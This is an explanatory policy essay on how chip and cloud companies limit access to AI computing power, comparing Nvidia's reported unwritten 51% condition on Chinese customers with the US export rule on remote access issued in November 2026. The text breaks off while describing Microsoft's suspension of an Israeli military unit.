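# Turning voluntary limits on AI computing power by chip and cloud companies into binding supply controls

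## Who supplies AI computing power and how supply can be limited

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They buy specialised chips or rent time on chips in another company's data centre. Few companies design, make, assemble and rent out these chips, so one company's restriction on its sales can slow a developer or shut it out. A restriction is a voluntary limit if the supplier chose it and can legally drop it, and a binding control if the supplier cannot waive it and someone else checks for and punishes breaches. The United States has had binding controls on exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In 2026 a voluntary limit at Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, came only a few weeks before a new federal rule.

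Compute attracts this attention because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which anyone who has them can copy and share. Chips are harder to hide and easier to withhold. A large AI project needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of electricity, an inspector can count them, and a seller can refuse to sell them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised systems could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and limits on supply would do little about those.

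### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

Nvidia's data-centre chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that has brought an EUV machine to market, and the machines of its two main rivals, Nikon and Canon, lack the precision that AI chips need. Chinese manufacturers have made AI chips with older lithography machines, though at higher cost and with more defective chips.

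ASML's machines go to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Those figures cover all contract-made chips. TSMC has a larger share of the most advanced chips, for which the OECD cites a 2024 estimate of 90%. The OECD also cites a statement by TSMC's management that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) use the company's technology.

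Intel and Samsung are trying to catch up with TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both had products from their newest "2-nanometre" processes on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those products were laptop and phone processors, and a chip designer cannot switch foundries quickly. *TSMC Risk*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, reports that it takes years to get a chip working on a new process, and quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build.

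An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung's HBM revenue passed SK Hynix's in the third quarter.

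Nvidia designs and sells chips but owns no foundry, so it pays other companies to make them. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI. GPUs, originally built for video games, do many calculations at once. AMD is Nvidia's nearest competitor. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, strengthens its position because it has in effect become the industry standard for programming GPUs.

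The 80% figure overstates Nvidia's control of AI compute as a whole because it leaves out chips that large technology companies design for their own use, mainly Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.) The world total was then about 20 million on the same measure, so roughly a fifth of all AI compute came from a design that Nvidia does not control. For years an outside developer could use such chips only through their owner's cloud, but Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, now plans to sell them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic, according to a methodology note by Epoch AI (2026). A developer that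 Nvidia turned away could then try to buy TPUs instead, at least if it could adapt its software.

Assemblers then mount the finished chips in servers. Among the largest are Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron in Taiwan, and Dell and Supermicro in the United States. None of them dominates this step as ASML and TSMC dominate theirs, but they complicate any limit on sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip designers often deliver to an assembler rather than to the company that will run the chips. A designer that wants to decide who gets its chips therefore has to know who its direct customers supply.

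A few very large companies own most AI servers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also the three largest cloud companies, and together they have over 60% of the general cloud market, according to the OECD. Other cloud companies, known as neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. They include CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda.

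The last link in the supply chain is the developer, and the best-known developers own little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Epoch AI stresses that these estimates are tentative. If they are roughly right, much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading labs, and a developer that lost one supplier could bid for it.

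Several companies hold more than one of these roles. The table shows how Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta combine them, according to the OECD and Epoch AI.

| Company | Chip designer | Cloud landlord | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes; TPUs supply most of its compute | Yes; Anthropic is a major tenant | Yes, through Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | Yes (Trainium and Inferentia), but it relies more on Nvidia | Yes; Anthropic is a major tenant | Yes, with a lab that appears less advanced than Google's or Meta's |
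| Microsoft | Yes, but it relies more on Nvidia | Yes; OpenAI is a major tenant, and Microsoft also rents from neoclouds to serve its customers | Yes, with a lab that appears less advanced than Google's or Meta's |
| Meta | Yes, but it relies more on Nvidia | No; it rents from Google and CoreWeave | Yes, through Meta Superintelligence Labs |

Some suppliers of computing power also develop AI, which matters for any limit that depends on a supplier's good faith. When Google restricts a cloud customer that builds AI models, it may also be restricting a competitor of Google DeepMind, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Google acted to uphold the limit or to hold back a rival. Suppliers can also have a financial reason to supply their rivals. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, which develops AI and built its own data centres in Memphis, agreed to rent all of one of them, Colossus 1, to its rival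 Anthropic. Anthropic is to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second, according to Epoch AI.

### Four things a supplier can limit

A supplier can limit who buys its products. The simplest way is to refuse to serve a named company or country. A more careful supplier runs a know-your-customer check, which means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a stricter rule in 2023, under which suppliers would sell chips only to firms that can show their uses are safe and ethical. The weakness of these limits is that the first buyer can resell or rent a chip to someone the supplier would have refused.

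A supplier can also decide how much each customer gets. Cloud companies do this whenever chips run short, and Vipra and Myers West mention reports from 2023 that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware. The largest limit on quantity so far was unrelated to safety. TSMC cut its capital spending in 2023 and 2024, while the companies that buy from its customers were racing to build data centres, and Stratechery attributes the later shortage of AI chips to that caution. TSMC has since raised its budget, to between $52 billion and $56 billion for 2026, but Wei expects that money to add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027. One supplier's decision can therefore hold back the whole industry, but the effect takes years and the supplier can't choose which developers it affects. The shortage also gives suppliers leverage over their customers.

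Limits on use can distinguish between training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data, which takes many chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. One answer takes very little computing power, but a popular product gives so many that inference can use more in total than training did. A supplier could allow inference but forbid large training runs, or forbid particular applications such as weapons design. Cloud companies can enforce such terms more easily than chip sellers because they keep the chips in their own buildings and can monitor activity and cut off access, whereas a chip seller knows little about how a chip is used after delivery.

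Finally, a supplier can limit what the hardware is able to do. When US export rules barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips from China, the company offered reduced versions, the A800 and H800. Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious designs, including chips with capped connections to other chips, so that nobody can join them into a very large cluster, and chips that a regulator could restrict remotely. Another idea is an inference-only chip, which runs existing models but is impractical for training new ones. A built-in limit remains when the chip is resold, but the designer has to choose it before manufacture, and it doesn't affect the millions of ordinary chips already in use.

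### When a limit is binding

Any of these limits can be voluntary or binding. As a working test, a limit is binding if the rule is stated, the supplier cannot waive it, someone outside the company checks compliance, and a breach brings a penalty.

Suppose a chip designer refuses to sell to a developer because it distrusts the developer's safety practices. This refusal is not binding. If the designer has published no policy, the developer cannot tell what would satisfy the designer. The executive who made the decision can reverse it the next day. No outsider checks whether the developer gets the chips through a reseller or a neocloud. If the designer gives in, it gains a sale and pays no fine.

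Publishing the policy would fix only the first of these. Writing the policy into the customer's contract would help more, because a court could award damages for a breach, but the supplier and customer could still agree to change the terms.

The test measures whether a limit will still hold once the supplier wants to drop it, not how much the limit restricts a developer's access to chips. A voluntary refusal by a company with most of the market can leave a developer short of chips this quarter, while a binding control with few inspectors and a small fine may not stop anyone.

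### Units of measurement and export licences

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chip speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise but faster to compute with. Several laws specifically cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 1,600 years to do that much work, and 20,000 of them would need about a month. Real training runs take longer because the chips run well below full speed.

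US export rules measure the chip instead of the training run. Their unit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. For the H100 at 8 bits, the peak rate is about 989.5 trillion steps a second:

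TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8, because it runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that speed usually falls in this way as bit length rises, so multiplying the two stops a designer from lowering a chip's score by quoting a different number format. The US government set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 when it revised its chip controls in October 2023, less than a third of the H100's score. TPP is a theoretical measure that leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, so two chips with equal TPP can perform quite differently in practice.

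An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination, customer or use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. An exporter first looks up its product on the BIS control list, where total processing performance (TPP) is one of the criteria for AI chips, then considers the country, the buyer and the intended use. If that combination calls for a licence and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for one. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Exporting without a required licence can bring a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison. Some requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden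 use or user, which legally includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. A chip seller that sees signs of a front company and decides not to ask may therefore have "knowledge" of the real customer.

A licence requirement passes the four-part test for the supplier, since Nvidia cannot release itself from the restriction. The government can do so by granting a licence or changing the rule, and it has. Tighter US controls interrupted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, but Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200 there.

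## From Nvidia's unwritten limit to a federal rule in 2026

For several years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's most advanced chips could rent time on them in other countries, which is known as remote access. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy them freely. But BIS did not say whether a Malaysian cloud company was buying chips "for" a Chinese entity if it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to a customer in Beijing. Its general advice on cloud computing suggested that such rentals were allowed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had said that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends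 the user no goods, software or technology.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and operators in the region built data centres to rent computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting gave Chinese customers the same computing power and appeared to be lawful.

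### BIS guidance in May 2025 and May 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set different limits for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready, but BIS issued guidance at the same time, some of which dealt with cloud companies.

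According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for a firm based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters must resolve a red flag before shipping. BIS said it was concerned that the models could be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model with such a use also risked being added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to export to. The guidance did not ban rentals to Chinese customers, and a cloud company that trained an ordinary commercial model for one of them could still argue that it was acting legally.

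BIS issued further guidance on 31 May 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, summarise it as requiring an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS (2026) added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance therefore affected who could buy chips. It made clear that the next order from a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia would need a licence, but gave no new instruction to Malaysian-owned data centres with Chinese tenants.

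### Nvidia's 51% condition

Nvidia reportedly went further that summer. In November 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to get at least 51% of their business from customers outside China. Nvidia had set no such limit before. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* dates the condition to the summer and adds that it covers Nvidia's customers worldwide. It applies only to future contracts. Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers passed it on by word of mouth, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that the company does not seem to have put it in any document.

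Nvidia also keeps a list of companies approved to buy its AI chips. During 2026 it cut the number of approved buyers in Asia by more than half, according to TechRadar, and made its compliance checks stricter. Cloud companies in the region had to get onto this shorter list and then find enough customers outside China. A Singapore-based cloud provider told the *Financial Times* that such customers were hard to find outside the United States and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

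It isn't clear how strictly Nvidia meant to enforce the condition. TechRadar reports that cloud companies had to show enough demand from elsewhere before Nvidia would continue to deal with them. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites the technology news site The Information, which described the condition as non-mandatory guidance that had not yet become a rule. Because the condition was unwritten, both accounts could be true of different customers.

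Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the condition, according to an AFP report in Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. The company replied that Washington has long wanted cloud companies worldwide to use American hardware and to seek customers wherever they can find them. That reply is hard to reconcile with a limit on Chinese customers. The evidence for the condition therefore comes only from several unnamed newspaper sources, who agree on the 51% figure.

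The reports disagree on what the 51% is a share of. Yeni Şafak refers to a cloud company's services, World Journal to its sales and TechRadar mainly to its revenue. The choice could decide whether a company passes. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and rents 4,000 of them to Chinese customers at $3 an hour and 6,000 to other customers at $2 an hour. Chinese customers use 40% of the chips, well under the limit, but provide half of the revenue, which is over it. In practice, Chinese customers may well pay more, because they have fewer providers to choose from. TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market, while one sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026. Rents may not differ by as much as these purchase prices.

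### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

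The main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the US export regulations. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that provides certain companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the section does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre, as The National Law Review points out.

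Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips involved. An H100 scores about 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 H100s stay within the threshold and the 758th crosses it. The National Law Review estimates scores for newer hardware, from which the other limits in this table follow.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Most units without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
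| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 racks |

The threshold is fixed, so it will allow fewer and fewer chips as they get faster. It is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP a year that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import without a licence.

BIS has not clarified whether the 12,000,000 limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If it applied to each, a data centre could rent 757 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. Most legal summaries point to a single total. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, and The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) refers to compute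 made available to "covered entities" in the plural. But a summary in The National Law Review (2026) refers to access for "a company", which could mean a separate limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists how access is added up among the main issues on which industry should consider commenting. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

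BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large Chinese contract among several buildings on one network. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 757 H100s from each of several unconnected clouds, but it would have trouble using them for one large training run, because connecting the sites could make them linked data centres.

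#### What sellers and data centres have to check

Because section 744.24 depends on what the sender knows, BIS has made it harder to claim ignorance. If a server maker wants to sell to a cloud company in Thailand, for example, BIS expects it to obtain the results of the cloud company's know-your-customer checks and to be able to hand them over. Those checks must cover whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of the cloud company's customers, so that a Chinese firm cannot evade the rule by setting up a subsidiary under another name. If the cloud company can't or won't provide the information, the server maker must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knows of a forbidden use.

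According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when remote access is used to train or supply models for covered companies. For example, a cloud may rent chips to a Singaporean AI developer that no Chinese owner controls, and the developer may use them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The chip seller therefore has reason to ask which companies the cloud's customers serve.

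The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts with European tenants and later gives Chinese ones more than the permitted amount, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the current operator had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the buyer about this duty in advance. BIS makes whoever holds the chips responsible as well as the seller, which sees little of how they are used after delivery.

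Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold, and did not say which prohibition such a licence would release an operator from.

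#### Five countries and two exemptions

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement applies however the chips will be used, so sending them to a Malaysian-owned cloud with no Chinese customers also requires a licence. The Commerce Department can add more countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department may also take measures against governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions.

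Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as their supplier reports its shipments to them each month. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore keep equipping data centres in Malaysia without these licences, while a local competitor has to apply. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, under which a US-owned data centre abroad needs a licence for large Chinese customers like any other.

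The exemption from section 744.24 covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. A data centre can provide Chinese companies with any amount of computing power solely for this purpose if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so a Chinese video app could rent thousands of chips to rank clips but could not use them to run a chatbot.

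#### The older 50% test

BIS also maintains that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale reports that BIS considers an export to have been "for" a Chinese entity if that entity remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS invited companies that had breached this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals "contestable". Lawyers also dispute whether BIS has the authority to control rentals at all, because Congress has not passed the proposed Remote Access Security Act.

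### The two limits compared

If Nvidia's condition counts chips, a foreign data centre with 10,000 H100s and no other sites can rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. Under section 744.24, it can rent 757 to them, or about 8% of the total, before anyone needs a licence. It may be able to rent them more with a licence, since BIS decides applications case by case.

The difference is large enough to affect what a Chinese customer could train. Several AI laws begin to apply at 10^26 operations. Running at their full 8-bit speed, 4,900 H100s would perform that many in about four months, while 757 would take more than two years. Real runs would take longer in both cases.

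Nvidia's ceiling also rises as a cloud company grows. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent out 49,000 to Chinese customers under the 51% condition, but still only 757 under the rule. Nvidia's condition is stricter than the rule for operators with fewer than about 1,545 H100s. A data centre with 1,000, for example, could rent only 490 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's condition.

The table applies the four-part test for a binding limit to each of them.

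| Test | Nvidia's 51% condition | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule stated? | Only verbally, and reports differ on what it measures | Yes, in published regulations, with some terms undefined |
| Can the supplier waive it? | Yes | No; only BIS can grant a licence |
| Does an outsider check compliance? | No known outside check | BIS can, using records that suppliers and data centres collect |
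| Does a breach bring a penalty? | A cloud may lose its supply, but Nvidia pays nothing if it makes an exception | Yes, including fines and prison for wilful violations |

Nvidia's condition fails all four parts as a limit on Nvidia, but it can still bind a cloud company in practice. A company that depends on Nvidia for its next order may obey a salesperson's remark as readily as a regulation, and it can't appeal to anyone if the salesperson has misunderstood the policy.

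Section 744.24 passes, though its outside checks are somewhat weak because BIS does not inspect each data centre before chips arrive. BIS relies on the seller to question the cloud company and on the cloud company to question its tenants, and both want the sale. The presumption of knowledge is meant to offset that interest by placing the legal risk on a seller that accepts a vague answer.

### The first weeks under the rule

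Within a week of the rule taking effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries that BIS had just added. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) carried the report on 26 November. Server makers including Dell and Supermicro told clients in the four countries that Nvidia would not let them deliver their orders, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

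The rule requires a halt for any buyer without a US parent until BIS grants a licence, but buyers did not know how to get one. A cloud executive complained to the *Financial Times* that there was "no guidance on execution" while the 90 days were running, and described the result as "sheer chaos in the region". The rule also gives sellers a reason to refuse business that it allows, because checking the ownership of every tenant costs money and a mistake can lead to prosecution. A seller with other buyers waiting may avoid any cloud that has Chinese customers, even one far below the threshold.

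A lot of trade is at stake. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before, according to Engadget. That figure does not show how many chips stayed in Singapore or served Chinese customers. Governments in the region were also starting to ask questions. In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

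In the week of the reported halt, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, which had leased access to Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, to the Entity List. Nvidia and other suppliers now need a licence to ship it anything that US export rules cover. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke those rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned four days before BIS released the rule, and the company reinstated him only days before news of the halt. Nvidia therefore had to begin working out its response during a leadership change and an investigation into a former buyer of its chips, either of which could have made it more cautious than the rule required.

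### Why Nvidia may have acted first

Nvidia hasn't acknowledged the condition or given a reason for it. One plausible reason is that it expected regulation. By the summer of 2026, BIS had issued two sets of guidance in about a year and had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over rentals. Nvidia could see that renting to Chinese companies might soon become illegal, or that officials might decide it already was.

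The 51% figure fits this explanation. A cloud that does at least 51% of its business outside China does at most 49% inside it, just below the 50% in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. Nvidia may have known of that reading before November, or guessed it. It may instead have chosen a bare majority because half is an obvious place to draw a line. The two tests also differ. BIS asks whether a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre, whereas Nvidia reportedly looks at a cloud's whole business. A cloud with two data centres of equal size could rent 90% of one to a single Chinese company and none of the other to Chinese customers. Its Chinese share would be 45%, which would satisfy Nvidia, but the first data centre would fail BIS's test.

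If Nvidia set the 51% condition because it expected regulation, the condition was closer to early compliance than to self-restraint, and it is weak evidence of how suppliers behave when they expect no regulation. But other motives would also explain the condition. Nvidia may have wanted to protect its reputation in Washington as scrutiny of Chinese access grew. The condition may also have cost Nvidia little, since chips were scarce and other buyers would take any it refused to sell to a cloud company. Comparing Nvidia with AMD would help separate these motives, because AMD faced the same guidance from BIS. If AMD set no similar condition, expected regulation could not be the whole explanation.

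There is less reason to think that Nvidia's condition led to the federal rule. BIS said it was acting to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, a practice that was already years old when Nvidia's sales staff began to mention 51%. The condition also failed to prevent a stricter limit, if that was its purpose. In the 10,000-chip data centre, the rule let Chinese customers use without a licence less than a sixth of the chips that Nvidia's condition would have allowed.

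## The case for leaving limits to the suppliers

Speed is a main attraction for people who would leave supply limits to the suppliers. Nvidia changed its terms for cloud companies months before BIS changed the law. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, set out the basic claim in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), a message to employees, writing that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. President Trump takes a similar view of AI developers. He described the safety accord he signed with six companies in September 2026 as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has ruled out federal AI regulation.

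Nvidia itself takes a more modest position, accepting that Congress and the administration decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026). The company defends selling as widely as possible everywhere else. So no single company or official makes the whole case for private limits, and its parts come from people who also accept some legal controls.

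### Knowledge, speed and correction

A supplier sees what its customers order, where they want it delivered and who pays, while a regulator often has to ask for this information. A supplier can also stop the next shipment to a customer it suspects without drafting a rule, and resume if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Governments correct themselves more slowly. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the Trump administration abandoned it that May, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict remote access by regulation until November 2026.

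The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, supports the claim that suppliers can act faster than the government. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026 (Engadget, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*), about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, but a company doesn't have to weigh a trade truce when it refuses a customer.

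The Megaspeed case, though, is a poor example of a supplier knowing its customer. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia acted only after investigators asked for its records. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and prosecutors have not finished their work. But if they prove diversion, government officials will have known more about Megaspeed than Nvidia's chief executive did.

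### How a supplier can refuse

The gentlest way for a supplier to limit a customer is allocation. When chips are scarce, a seller can put a customer at the back of the queue without accusing it of anything or breaking a contract. Nvidia has already said that customers in the United States and allied countries should get the best chips first, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. Allocation stops working when the shortage ends, because the seller then has enough chips for everyone.

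A resale clause reaches one step further down the supply chain. The buyer promises not to pass the chips on without the seller's consent, or to pass them on only to companies that accept the same terms. If the buyer breaks the promise, the seller can refuse its next order or sue for damages. But the seller will have trouble getting the chips back, since it has no contract with whoever now holds them. If an assembler buys the chips from the designer and sells them to the data centre, the assembler has to put the same clause in its own contracts. A clause that covers only resale would not restrict remote access, because a cloud company that rents out a chip still owns it.

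Cloud companies rely more on acceptable-use terms, which limit what a customer may do with the service. Microsoft (2025) applies an Acceptable Use Policy and an AI Code of Conduct to all its customers. These require precautions such as human oversight and access controls, and forbid using its cloud or AI services to harm people or organisations. Smith adds that the standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Such terms give the company contractual grounds to cut off a customer, but someone must first discover the breach, and Microsoft says it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

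Site inspections are meant to address that problem for hardware. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its staff would visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were in permitted places. It will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets a customer verify the identity and location of its Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them. Business Today reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that is a small part of the world's stock of AI chips.

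Both checks would catch a chip that had left Malaysia for China, but they could both miss one that stayed in Malaysia while a company in Beijing rented it, since the chip would be where Nvidia expected it. To detect such rentals, Nvidia needs the cloud company's customer records. The November programme is also hard to count as purely voluntary, because Nvidia announced it two weeks after BIS released the remote-access rule and during an investigation into one of its former buyers.

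Inspectors also need someone senior to report to. Nvidia's board has created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and the company is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to both the board and the chief executive. *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the national security and trade compliance teams were to report directly to Kress while Huang was out of office. A sales manager may find it harder to suppress a warning that goes straight to the board. But the directors still answer to Nvidia's shareholders and can dissolve the committee.

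The last resort is to suspend a cloud account. It is also the fastest method, since the provider doesn't have to recover anything.

### Microsoft's suspension of an Israeli military unit

Microsoft used this power in September 2025 against a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, which buys software, AI services and space on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Earlier that year, employees and members of the public had complained that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. After interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents, Microsoft reported in May that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

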